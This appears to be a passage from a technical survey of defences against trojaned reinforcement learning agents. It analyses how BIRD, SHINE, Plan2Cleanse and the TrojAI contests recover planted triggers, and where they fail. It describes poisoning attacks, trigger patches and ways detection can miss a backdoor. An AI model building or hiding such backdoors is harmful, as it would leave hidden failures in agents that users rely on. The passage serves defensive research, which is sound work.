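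Excluding these patterns completely would also make the search miss an untargeted trigger. When an untargeted attacker stamps a frame, the predicted return is high for every move. The planted trigger changes the agent's behaviour, but its high score comes from the value network's response to the patch, not the move the agent picks.

Random draws also make the search noisy, and a single score has to guide changes to 7,056 pixels that all vary at once. With α = 1 and e = 0, the chance that nine particular pixels all brighten by more than 0.8 in the same draw is one in a billion, so a single draw is very unlikely to produce the full patch. The search has to build the patch gradually, which works only if part of the patch raises the score on its own. Neural networks often respond somewhat to part of a pattern, but an attacker could try to train a policy and value network that respond only to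 the complete pattern.

The search is nevertheless fast in practice. Yu and colleagues measured 12 minutes for BIRD's trigger recovery and 4.8 hours for SHINE's, and attributed the difference to BIRD's early convergence. They also allowed SHINE 10,000 episodes and BIRD 1,000. Per allowed episode, SHINE took 1.7 seconds and BIRD took 0.7, a much smaller gap than the one between their total times. Repairing the policy took BIRD another 1.13 hours.

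Chen, Chin and colleagues report running BIRD with much less data, about 30,000 game steps for Pong and 50,000 for Breakout. Yu and colleagues timed it over 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, which could amount to two million steps. Results for BIRD may therefore differ between papers partly because the search ran for different lengths of time.

### Clean policies and natural weaknesses

The search returns a pattern even for a normally trained policy, which has no false reward to exploit. Chen, Guo and colleagues expect this pattern to be harmless. If the value network learned from true rewards, a pattern that raises its prediction should lead the agent to better moves and a higher actual return. If the agent already plays well, or the game is too complicated for any small pattern to help, the pattern should have little effect. In both cases the actual return should not fall, and BIRD relies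 on this to detect trojaned policies.

Their argument leaves out patterns that make the position look better than it is. In Pong, a bright spot near the opponent's edge might resemble a ball that is about to win the point. A clean value network could predict a high return for such a frame, and the prediction would be correct if the ball were real. In the earlier example, the prediction averages about 2.5 over a rally and peaks at 3.0, so a pattern that made every frame look like a winning moment would raise it by about 0.5 on average. The planted patch raises it by 1, so the search should select that patch on a trojaned policy. On a clean policy, the search may select the fake ball, and an agent that reacted to it could lose points.

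A defender could instead search directly for whatever makes the agent lose. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyCleanse*, did this for two-player games by training an opponent to find moves that lower the agent's return. Chen, Chin and colleagues use a similar objective in Plan2Cleanse, choosing a sequence of opponent moves to maximize

E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−rₜ)],

where rₜ is the agent's actual reward at step t. They explore the sequences with a tree search that needs no gradients and no value network.

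This objective also favours natural weaknesses. Guo and colleagues note that agents in competitive games are vulnerable to adversarial opponents even without a trojan. The table compares how different patterns should affect the predicted and actual return, assuming the value network learned the attacker's false rewards.

| Pattern | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Rises | Falls |
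| Natural weakness | No consistent change | Falls |
| Hint that improves the agent's moves | Rises | Rises |
| False picture of a winning position | Rises | May fall |

Searching for a low actual return finds natural weaknesses as well as planted triggers. BIRD mostly avoids natural weaknesses by searching for a high predicted return instead, but this search can also find helpful hints and false winning positions. BIRD then checks the actual return, which removes the hints, and requires a nearly complete collapse, which should remove most false winning positions.

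Chen, Chin and colleagues ran their full procedure on clean policies in every environment and found no valid triggers, so natural weaknesses did not cause false alarms in their tests. They accept a sequence as a trigger only if it reliably produces the intended malicious behaviour, under rules written for each environment. In a race between humanoid robots, for example, a defender might require that the agent falls over. These rules exclude many accidental losses, but the defender must know in advance what a trojaned agent would do. If BIRD's value network learned the false rewards, it supplies some of that information without the defender having to specify it.

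### Smaller false rewards and no rewards at all

BIRD has a weaker signal to search for when an attacker needs only a small false reward. In the Pong example, a false reward of 0.3 would raise the value network's prediction less than a false winning position does, and the search could return the wrong pattern even on a trojaned policy. When Yu and colleagues tested an attack that keeps its changes to the reward within bounds, the share of lost performance that BIRD restored fell from 0.883 to 0.641.

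The result fits this explanation but is not strong evidence for it. SHINE's score fell more against the same attack, from 1.074 to 0.722, so something other than a less inflated value network may have made the trojan harder to remove. The scores also come from repaired policies, so they measure recovered triggers only indirectly. Yu and colleagues were also presenting a competing defence that does not use rewards.

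Chen, Guo and colleagues also apply BIRD to the two-player agents of Wang, Javed and colleagues, treating Δ as the change that the opponent's trigger move makes to the observation. Those agents learned by imitation, so the reason for maximizing the predicted return does not apply to them. A value network supplied with such an agent would make the inflated predictions only if someone had separately trained it on false rewards.

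The same difficulty affects many newer robot controllers. Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements. *TrapVLA* (2026) gives the standard imitation objective for continuous actions, which minimizes

E[‖a − f(I, T)‖₁],

where I is the image, T is the instruction, a is the series of movements in a demonstration and f(I, T) is the model's output. To plant a trojan, the attacker adds demonstrations of the robot failing when a trigger is present, and the model learns to copy those as well. The objective contains no prediction of future reward for a search to maximize. A defender could train a new value network on clean play, but it would learn only the true rewards and would contain no trace of the attack. In *TrapVLA* the trigger is also a phrase at the start of the instruction, so a search over pixels would miss it.

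A gradient search could still look for patterns that change the robot's movements, but choosing a target would be difficult. *TMT* (2026), which detects trojans in these models while the robot is running, illustrates three attacks on a simulated task of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. A white patch makes the robot move away from the objects. A "toxic box" makes it carry off the box instead of the groceries. A red dot is part of a trigger that makes it open the gripper too early. A search for patterns that open the gripper would find only the third trigger. A search for any large change in movement could find all three, but also weaknesses that nobody planted.

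Other recent defences for these robots also work on the incoming images instead of searching the finished model for a trigger. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) reconstructs visual tokens, the pieces into which the model divides an image, to erase the trigger's effect. *TrustVLA* (2026) is for users who can inspect the model's internal activity and alter each image before the robot acts, but cannot retrain the model. It handles compact visual triggers of unknown location, size and appearance. If a trigger tints the whole image or cannot be separated from an object in the task, it aims to detect the problem and fail safely, but does not guarantee that the robot can finish the task.

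## Testing whether a recovered pattern is a planted trigger

A search returns a pattern even from a clean policy, so the defender needs a second test to decide whether the pattern is a trigger. Neural Cleanse uses the pattern's size. BIRD puts the pattern into the game and measures how much return the agent loses.

### The return-drop test

Chen, Guo and colleagues first let the agent play K episodes in the clean environment and average its real return, η̄(π). The agent then plays another K episodes with the recovered pattern Δ added to its observation at every step, which gives a second average, η̄(π, Δ). The test computes

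φ = (η̄(π, Δ) − η̄(π)) / η_max,

where η_max puts games with different scoring on a common scale. If φ is −0.9 or lower, the policy counts as trojaned. In the two-player games, the test adds Δ to the true state of the game as well as to the agent's observation.

A good copy of a planted trigger should bring φ close to −1. If patterns recovered from clean policies are harmless, as Chen, Guo and colleagues expect, their φ should be positive or near zero. They chose a low threshold of −0.9 to avoid false alarms, because their defender has only the policy being tested and no clean policies to establish a normal range.

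### What η_max would have to be

In Breakout, the planted patch cuts the average score from 298 to 8.0, a loss of 290 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, the planted trigger cuts the victim's win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%, a loss of 36.3 percentage points. For these losses to bring φ to the threshold of −0.9, η_max can be at most 322 points in Breakout and 40.3 percentage points in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

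Chen, Guo and colleagues define η_max only as "the maximum reward difference of the environment", and the main paper gives no value for any game. Read literally, η_max is the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns, which would also guarantee that φ stays between −1 and 1, as they state. On this reading, φ would be −290/864, or −0.34, in Breakout, which has two walls of bricks worth 432 points each, and −0.36 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the range is 100 percentage points. The test would miss both trojans even if the search had recovered the trigger perfectly.

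Dividing by the agent's own clean score works better. The table shows the results of applying both divisors to the planted triggers in all nine scenarios in the main experiment. QMIX, like COMA, is an algorithm for training a StarCraft team.

| Scenario | No trigger | Planted trigger | φ, dividing by clean score | φ, dividing by 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8.0 | −0.97 | |
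| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | −0.97 | |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | −0.99 | |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | −0.92 | |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | −0.91 | −0.68 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | −0.99 | −0.92 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | −0.69 | −0.36 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.9% | 11.2% | −0.61 | −0.18 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | −0.55 | −0.27 |

When the divisor is the clean score, all six patch triggers pass the threshold, two of them narrowly, but none of the two-player triggers pass. Dividing by the loss under the planted trigger would always give exactly −1, but a defender would already need the trigger to calculate that loss.

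A recovered pattern might do more damage than the planted trigger because the test applies it for the whole episode, while the opponent's trigger is a short series of moves at the start. In the ant race, the hundred-step trigger that Wang, Javed and colleagues tested would give a φ of −0.90 with the clean win rate as the divisor, so a long trigger could just about reach the threshold.

How ties are scored can also change the result. In the humanoid version of the race, which is not among the nine scenarios, most of the triggered games ended in ties. If a win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the average return would fall only from −0.05 to −0.11, and a defender using this measure would hardly notice the trojan.

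### Return drop against pattern size

Chen, Guo and colleagues trained five trojaned and five clean policies for each of the nine scenarios and tested how well each method could tell them apart. Neural Cleanse and Pixel scored poorly in all six patch scenarios, four of which used untargeted attacks. BIRD had a much higher F1 score than both in every patch scenario, and its score was perfect or nearly perfect in some scenarios.

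Chen, Guo and colleagues then ran an ablation to test how much of this success came from measuring return. In three scenarios, they kept the same ten policies and the patterns BIRD had found for them, but judged each policy by the number of features its pattern altered. They counted a policy as trojaned if that number was below a threshold. They say they tuned this threshold carefully and report the best result.

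| Scenario | F1 using return drop | F1 using pattern size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With only ten policies, it is often possible to infer the mistakes from the scores. The 0.909 in Qbert means one false alarm. The 0.667 in You-Shall-Not-Pass could mean three correct detections and one false alarm, or four correct detections and three false alarms, but flagging all ten policies would score the same. BIRD's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass is therefore weak evidence that it can detect an opponent's trigger, and is hard to reconcile with the claim of "nearly perfect" detection at a threshold of −0.9.

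The scores for pattern size are harder to explain. No combination of hits and false alarms among five trojaned and five clean policies gives an F1 score of 0.347 or 0.263. The nearest possible scores are 0.333 and 0.364 for the first, and 0.250 and 0.286 for the second. The reported scores might be averages over several runs, but the main paper describes only one set of ten policies per scenario. All three size scores are also below 0.667, which a tuned threshold should always be able to reach, since setting it above the largest pattern flags every policy. So Chen, Guo and colleagues can't have tuned the threshold to maximize F1 on these ten policies.

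The ablation also tests pattern size under unfavorable conditions. BIRD's patterns contain small changes in many pixels, so the number of pixels counted as changed depends heavily on the defender's cut-off. The ablation also compares patterns from different policies, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the patterns for different actions within one policy. Return drop is probably the better measure for BIRD's patterns, but how much better is uncertain.

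### Other shapes, sizes and poisoning rates

Chen, Guo and colleagues also varied the attack in Space Invaders. Their default trigger was a 3×3 square, and the default poisoning rate, the share of training states that the attacker alters, was 0.1. They trained five new trojaned policies for each variation. The error columns in the table were calculated from the F1 scores, since with ten policies only one combination of errors could produce each score. The last column gives the repaired policies' average game score when the planted trigger was present, after repair by BIRD.

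| Trigger | Poisoning rate | F1 | Trojaned policies missed | Clean policies flagged | Score with trigger after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 543 |
| Circle | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0 | 1 | 501 |
| Triangle | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 575 |
| 5×5 square | 0.1 | 0.833 | 0 | 2 | 557 |
| 7×7 square | 0.1 | 0.889 | 1 | 0 | 629 |
| 3×3 square | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 544 |
| 3×3 square | 0.4 | 0.889 | 1 | 0 | 428 |

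BIRD found 33 of the 35 trojaned policies, so it does not depend on the trigger being a small square. The repaired agents played reasonably well in every variation. The weakest agents came from the most heavily poisoned training and scored 428 with the trigger and 471 without it.

The false alarms are more surprising, because every row uses the same five clean policies. BIRD cleared all five in the default test, but flagged one in the test with circles and two in the test with 5×5 squares. Changing the attacker's trigger cannot affect a clean policy, so the verdicts must have changed because of chance in the search or the test episodes, or because the settings differed between runs. A defender could check for this by repeating the search several times on the same policy.

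Five clean policies are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged 45% of clean policies would still clear all five about one time in twenty. The F1 scores also come from sets that were half trojaned, which is unlikely among policies that people download. If 1 in 100 were trojaned and the error rates in the table held generally, with 3 false alarms in 35 verdicts on clean policies, then out of 10,000 policies BIRD would correctly flag 94 of the 100 trojaned ones and wrongly flag about 850 clean ones, so only about one flagged policy in ten would have a trojan.

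### Patterns that make a clean agent lose

The return-drop test assumes that no pattern the search finds will greatly reduce a clean policy's return. This assumption can fail because of universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a network on most of its inputs. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues, 2021) describes such patterns for three kinds of normally trained agent in Breakout, Freeway and Pong. The patterns cut the agents' return by up to 100%, even when no pixel could change by more than 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps between black and white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

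To build a pattern, Tekgul and colleagues recorded one episode and kept the states where the choice of action mattered most. They tested the pattern on these states one at a time. Whenever it failed to change the agent's action, they computed the smallest addition that would, added this to the pattern and trimmed any pixel that exceeded the limit. They repeated this until the pattern worked on enough states. One version applied the same changes to every frame in the agent's stack, so it did not need to distinguish new frames from old ones. Similar attacks also worked on two robot control tasks in MuJoCo.

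If a defender ran the return-drop test with one of the most damaging of these patterns, a clean policy would score close to −1. The test can therefore show that a pattern is harmful, but not that someone planted it.

Other attacks produce patterns that look even more like the output of trigger inversion. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes CopyCAT, which prepares a separate pattern for each action by maximizing that action's average probability over recorded observations. This is almost the Neural Cleanse objective without the mask and size penalty, but the target is an ordinary policy. *CIVA* (2026) still uses a universal perturbation for comparison, trained to push the agent's choices as far as possible from normal. The survey reports that universal patterns are less effective than patterns tailored to each observation.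 BIRD's search can tailor its patterns to the state, so it may find more damaging ones.

Chen, Guo and colleagues rely on BIRD's objective to distinguish planted triggers from universal perturbations. BIRD searches for a pattern with a high predicted return, whereas universal perturbations are designed to change or spoil the agent's actions. They also rely on the penalties for size and roughness to remove noise.

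The size penalty helps against faint noise. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 0.01 gives a total size of 70.6, compared with 9 for a solid 3×3 patch that changes each pixel by 1. The roughness penalty is lower for faint noise than for the patch because it squares the differences between neighbouring pixels. Even if every pixel moved in the opposite direction from its neighbours, the roughness would be only 5.6, compared with 12 for the patch, or 6 if the patch were in a corner. BIRD's protection against these perturbations therefore comes from its search objective and size penalty. A defender who found patterns in another way, such as by searching directly for a low return, could not rely on the return-drop test to reject such perturbations.

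BIRD's results suggest that the recovered pattern leaves most, but not all, of the clean policies tested unharmed. If Chen, Guo and colleagues computed F1 over the ten policies as they describe, BIRD flagged at least one clean policy in Qbert, in You-Shall-Not-Pass and in two of the Space Invaders variations. Each of those policies must have lost at least 90% of η_max when shown the recovered pattern.

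### Agents with little return to lose

The test can miss a trojan in a weak agent because the agent has less return to lose. Suppose η_max for Breakout is 298, the average clean score of the agents in the main experiment, and a weaker trojaned agent scores 150. If the trigger cuts its score to 8, φ is only −0.48. The Breakout agents that Yuan and colleagues retrained averaged 22.33 without the trigger, though their episodes may have been shorter. With the same η_max, a fall from that score to zero would give a φ of −0.07.

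Chen, Guo and colleagues apply the −0.9 threshold only to agents whose clean return is nearly optimal. When some trojaned agents are weaker, they recommend a "more conservative" threshold, which here must mean one closer to zero. That would catch more weak trojaned agents, but it would also flag strong clean agents that lost a moderate amount of return to an unplanted pattern.

Dividing by each agent's own clean return would give the weaker Breakout agent a φ of −0.95 without changing the threshold. This doesn't work in games where returns can be negative. A Pong agent that wins and loses equally often has an average return of zero, and dividing by zero is impossible. A better divisor is the distance from the agent's clean return to the worst possible return. In a game of Pong to 21 points, a fall from 0 to −21 would then give a φ of −1. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, φ would stay at −0.69 because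 the worst possible win rate is zero.

Dividing by a low clean win rate also magnifies sampling error. In Sumo, the clean win rate is 28.9%, and the planted trigger lowers it by 17.7 percentage points. If the defender ran 100 episodes with the trigger and 100 without, the standard error of this difference would be about 5.5 points, or 0.19 when divided by the clean win rate. With 1,000 episodes of each kind, the divided error would be 0.06.

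Untargeted trojans limit the test further, because an agent under the trigger earns roughly what random play does. If random play earns more than a tenth of the agent's clean score, φ cannot reach −0.9 with the clean score as the divisor, even if the search recovers the trigger exactly. A strong agent scores far more than random play, but an agent that has only half learned the game may not.

### Larger tests in the TrojAI programme

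The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran larger detection contests in its TrojAI programme, which also helped fund BIRD. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), gives results for three rounds on reinforcement learning policies. It reports detection performance as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

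| Round | Policies | Detectors included | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These scores are averages over detectors that had already passed an entry threshold, so they overstate how well a typical submission did. Teams could also submit repeatedly against the same hidden test policies and tune their detectors to them. The organizers held back another set of policies to check for this.

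The games and triggers differ from those in BIRD's experiments. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which the trojaned agent walks into. In Colorful Memory, the trigger is a pattern of colours on the walls, which the agent must remember after moving on. In Safety Gymnasium, the trigger is other objects following or flanking a wheeled robot, which then drives at an obstacle it should avoid.

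The lava trigger would complicate a return-drop test. If the defender added the cross only to the agent's observation, as BIRD does with patches, the agent would see lava that isn't in the game. It could walk onto those squares and survive, so the defender would have to place real lava in the game to see the full drop in return.

Unlike BIRD, detectors in the contest also had example policies with known labels, although sometimes very few. Only one example was available at the start when Majurski (2023) announced the first of these rounds in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*. For a simpler LavaWorld round a month earlier, the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* from NIST, the US standards institute that hosted the contest, provided a training set in which a known percentage of the agents were trojaned. BIRD also has to judge each policy using a threshold fixed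 in advance, whereas ROC-AUC only measures how well a detector ranks policies.

The rounds therefore show that detectors can separate trojaned from clean policies in larger collections, but they don't test BIRD's rule. Teams submitted a probability that each policy was trojaned, so the scores also don't measure whether anyone recovered a trigger.

The detectors were less accurate on the strongest agents. A return-drop test would be expected to show a different pattern, because these agents have the most return to lose. In Colorful Memory, the detectors' accuracy was about 94.9% on policies with an average clean reward below 0.915 and 85.4% on those at or above it. In Safety Gymnasium, it was 93.9% when the agent's success rate was below 98.5% and 84.5% when it was higher.

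## Finding trigger features by explaining the agent's actions

Neural Cleanse and BIRD build a pattern from scratch and test whether it changes the policy's actions. If the trigger has already appeared in the agent's recorded observations, the defender can instead look for the pixels that caused the agent's actions. SHINE looks for the smallest set of pixels that still produces the agent's action. When applied to Atari games, Plan2Cleanse removes one region of the screen at a time to find the region whose removal changes the action.

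### Choosing the time steps

Yuan and colleagues record episodes of the agent playing in its usual, possibly poisoned environment, along with their total rewards. Most recorded frames do not contain the trigger. In a Pong setup meant to match theirs, Chen, Chin and colleagues displayed the trigger in 25% of frames. SHINE therefore starts with a step-level stage that picks the moments in lost episodes that most affected the result, on the assumption that the trigger was usually present at those moments.

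For this stage SHINE uses *EDGE*, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed to explain ordinary agents. EDGE fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its states and actions, so it needs neither the policy's weights nor a value network. A recurrent network first reads the steps in order, turning each into a short list of numbers, hₜ, and the whole episode into another, e.

A Gaussian process then gives each step a value, fₜ. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. A kernel function defines the similarity, and EDGE uses

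k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′)),

where x and x′ are two of these lists and Θ holds learned weights. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. EDGE uses one kernel to compare steps and another to compare whole episodes. Across all the recorded steps, the values follow

f ~ N(0, αₜ²Kₜ + αₑ²Kₑ),

where Kₜ and Kₑ contain the two sets of similarities, and αₜ and αₑ set how much each one counts. Two moments when the ball is passing the agent's paddle can therefore get similar values even if they come from different games.

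Finally, EDGE predicts the outcome y from a weighted sum of the steps' values:

y ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T.

If the outcome is a win or a loss, a softmax function turns such sums into probabilities. The main version by Guo, Wu and colleagues learns one set of weights for all episodes. A trigger can appear at different times in different episodes, so SHINE instead uses a small network to compute each weight from hₜ and e. It then keeps the steps with the highest weights from the lost episodes.

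Guo, Wu and colleagues tested EDGE by forcing an agent to move randomly at 30 steps that EDGE often ranked as critical. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 19.9 to 30.3 points for steps chosen by four other methods. The advantage was much smaller in two MuJoCo games, where EDGE's steps lowered the win rate by 35.1 and 43.5 points, compared with 33.9 and 41.2 for the best alternative.

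They also tried a defence similar to SHINE, which came later. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an adversarial opponent beat the runner by deliberately falling over. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE ranked highest raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points. The runner had no trojan, but the result shows that EDGE can locate an opponent's harmful behaviour in a recording.

The steps that decide a game may not be the ones that contain the trigger. In a Pong episode that an ordinary agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the paddle missed the ball. A trojaned agent might be out of position because of a patch that appeared earlier. If the patch appears at random in 25% of frames, it will be in about 25% of the final frames, so choosing them is no better than choosing frames at random. To help SHINE, EDGE has to distinguish frames with the patch from neighbouring frames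 without it.

Some losses also have nothing to do with the trigger. The trojaned Pong agent in SHINE's tests scored 0.680 without the trigger and −0.010 with it. If every episode ended when one side won a point, the agent lost about 16% of episodes without the trigger and 50% with it, so nearly a third of its losses with the trigger might have happened anyway. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge such episodes but argue that the next stage will still identify only the trigger.

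Other methods could replace EDGE. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one by Liu and colleagues that learns to mask every frame it doesn't need for predicting the final reward. Another, by Saulières and colleagues, looks for the actions that mattered most to whether a given condition holds at the end of a sequence. The condition can be the agent's failure, so a defender could specify which kind of failure to explain.

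### Keeping the pixels that preserve the action

SHINE's feature-level stage takes the selected steps and learns a keep-or-drop probability θⱼ for every feature j of the observation. It draws a mask m from these probabilities, applies it to the observation and gives the result to the policy:

mⱼ ~ Bernoulli(θⱼ),  s̃ₜ = sₜ ∘ m,  ãₜ ~ π(s̃ₜ).

A mask entry of 1 keeps a feature, and an entry of 0 sets it to zero, which turns a pixel black. SHINE searches for a mask that drops as many features as possible while keeping the policy likely to choose its original action. All the selected steps share mask probabilities, just as all states share one mask in Neural Cleanse. The defender does not have to specify a target action because the recordings already contain the actions to explain.

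The probability of the recorded action is an average over every possible mask. An 84×84 frame has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ masks, so SHINE can't compute this average directly. It uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log Eₘ[π(a | s ∘ m)] ≥ Eₘ[log π(a | s ∘ m)].

SHINE maximizes the right side, which it can estimate from a few random masks. Suppose the policy chooses the recorded action with probability 0.98 when a certain pixel is kept and 0.05 when it is dropped. If θ = 0.5 for that pixel, the left side is −0.66 and the right side is −1.51. If θ = 1, both are −0.02. The lower bound therefore penalizes intermediate values of θ more heavily than the left side does, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

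A remaining problem is that a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. SHINE replaces it with a smooth approximation called the concrete distribution:

mⱼ ≈ σ([log(θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ)) + log(uⱼ / (1 − uⱼ))] / τ).

Here uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. Suppose θⱼ = 0.9. With τ = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a mask entry of 0.99, and a draw of u = 0.05 gives 0.18. With τ = 0.1, the same draws give almost exactly 1 and 0. Raising the temperature makes the gradients smoother, but the entries become less like real keep-or-drop choices, and the policy receives many partly dimmed pixels.

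The full objective is

maximize E_D[E_u[log π(a | s ∘ m)]] − λR(θ),

where D is the set of selected steps and R is an elastic-net penalty, a weighted combination of Σθⱼ and Σθⱼ². The first sum encourages the search to drop features. The second makes it cheaper to spread weight over several related features than to load it onto one, which may help keep the pixels of a patch together. As with BIRD's printed objective, an implementation has to subtract the penalty, although Yuan and colleagues print a plus sign. For continuous actions, they also print the distance between the original and masked actions where the objective needs its negative.

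Yuan and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. If R were the sum of the probabilities, keeping a pixel would improve the objective whenever it raised the average log-probability by more than 0.0001, which is a very small increase. In Pong, doubling λ raised the retrained agent's score with the trigger from 0.728 to 0.784, but tripling it lowered the score to 0.644. Tripling λ also lowered the score without the trigger from 0.734 to 0.522. That is a substantial loss, although they describe SHINE as insensitive to this setting.

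SHINE produces the recovered patch by averaging the values of the kept pixels over the selected steps. When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, SHINE averages sequences of observations instead. It discards any patch that alters more than a set share of the features, for example 5%.

This filter is loose for Atari games, since 5% of an 84×84 frame is 353 pixels and the usual trigger patch has 9. The ball and both paddles in Pong cover only a few dozen pixels, so a mask that selected them at similar moments could easily pass. For StarCraft, the filter may be too tight. The triggers in those tests covered 5% of the features, so a mask that matched the trigger perfectly would be exactly at the example threshold.

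Because SHINE does not test whether a policy has a trojan, it also retrains clean policies on any pattern that passes the filter. Retraining a clean Pong agent this way lowered its score without the trigger only from 0.778 to 0.769.

### A four-feature example

Suppose a simplified Pong observation has four features. The first is a corner pixel, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The others are the heights of the ball, the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle, from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top.

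When the corner pixel is 1, the trojaned policy chooses "down" with probability 0.98. When the pixel is 0, the policy moves the paddle towards the ball, or keeps it still if it is level with the ball, with probability 0.90, and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.05. The penalty is 0.1 for every feature kept.

At a step with the trigger, the observation is (1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6) and the agent moves down, although the ball is above its paddle. The first column gives the scores when every selected step looks like this. The second gives the scores when only half do, a quarter are ordinary steps with the observation (0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6), where the agent moves up, and a quarter are ordinary steps with (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6), where it moves down. Each score is the average log-probability of the recorded action minus the penalty, so the best mask has the score closest to zero.

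| Features kept | Trigger in every step | Trigger in half the steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Corner pixel | −0.12 | −1.61 |
| Agent's paddle | −0.21 | −0.93 |
| Ball and agent's paddle | −3.20 | −1.75 |
| Corner pixel, ball and agent's paddle | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| All four | −0.42 | −0.46 |

When every step contains the trigger, the best mask keeps only the corner pixel, so SHINE recovers the trigger exactly. When half the steps lack the trigger, the mask also has to account for the agent following the ball, so the best mask keeps the corner pixel, the ball and the agent's paddle, for an F1 score of 0.5. The corner pixel's average value is 0.5 instead of 1, so even the correct part of the recovered trigger has the wrong brightness.

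In the first column, the agent's paddle alone scores nearly as well as the trigger. Masking the ball's height sets it to 0, so the policy moves the paddle down as if the ball were at the bottom of the screen. The paddle did not cause the original move, but it leads to the same action once the ball's height is masked.

### The Pong ablation and the running time

Yuan and colleagues tested the step-level stage by leaving it out and learning the mask from all the recorded states. The table gives scores for the retrained Pong agents, an untreated agent, and agents retrained in two other ways.

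| Pattern used in retraining | Score with trigger | Score without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated agent | −0.010 | 0.680 |
| No pattern | 0.032 | 0.286 |
| FeatureRE | 0.124 | 0.293 |
| SHINE without the step-level stage | 0.109 | −0.023 |
| SHINE with both stages | 0.728 | 0.734 |

Under the trigger, the agent retrained with the step-level stage scored 0.728, while the agent retrained without that stage scored 0.109. The agent retrained without the stage also lost its ability to play when the trigger was absent, where its score fell to −0.023. If every episode ended with a point, this score means it won slightly less than half of them.

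Averaging over too many clean frames could explain both results. Suppose the trigger is white on a black background and appears in a quarter of the frames, so that its average brightness over all frames is 0.25. During retraining, SHINE treats a frame as poisoned if the masked region is close to this average. A clean frame differs from it by 0.25 and a frame with the trigger by 0.75, so SHINE could label clean frames as poisoned and poisoned frames as clean. It would then preserve the agent's response to the trigger and let its ordinary play change.

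In this simple model, more than half of the selected steps must contain the trigger for the average to be closer to the trigger than to the background, so EDGE would have to more than double the share from 25%. Nearly all the selected steps would have to contain the trigger to produce the almost exact match that Yuan and colleagues report in Pong. That is a demanding standard for a method that highlighted the final missed ball in ordinary play. Chen, Chin and colleagues also could not reproduce SHINE's published results.

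In the ablation, Yuan and colleagues measure the effect of the step-level stage by the retrained agent's score, which does not show how many of the selected steps contained the trigger. They say fidelity also fell without this stage, but give no figure. They ran the ablation only in Pong, with the default trigger.

The feature-level stage has less to explain when the trigger is untargeted, because the agent's actions are random. In Pong, a policy that chooses uniformly among six actions gives whichever action it took a log-probability of −1.79. Keeping the trigger preserves this value, but an entirely black frame might also make the policy act almost at random, and the penalty would then favour keeping nothing. SHINE still helped in the one untargeted test, also in Pong. With the trigger present, the agent scored 0.530 after SHINE's retraining, compared with 0.412 after retraining without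 a pattern. This gain of 0.118 is much smaller than the gain of about 0.70 against the targeted trigger.

SHINE's trigger recovery takes 12 hours on average on a single graphics processor, and retraining takes another 5. Yuan and colleagues found that recovery took between 10 and 12 hours for patches of several shapes and sizes. The method needs few recorded episodes. The retrained Pong agent scored 0.698 with the trigger present when they used 20 lost and 180 successful episodes, compared with 0.728 when they used 100 lost and 900 successful ones.

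### Removing one region at a time

Chen, Chin and colleagues use a simpler procedure to locate patches in Atari games. They divide the 84×84 frame into 49 cells of 12×12 pixels. For each frame, they record the policy's action, then inpaint one cell at a time, filling it in from the surrounding pixels, and check whether the action changes. If inpainting exactly one cell changes the action, that cell receives a vote. Otherwise, they discard the frame.

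After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the estimated location of the trigger. Averaging that cell's pixels over the frames in which it received a vote gives a rough picture of the patch. The procedure takes 50 queries per frame, or 50,000 for a thousand frames. Chen, Chin and colleagues describe it as a search tree of depth one, in which each move hides one cell.

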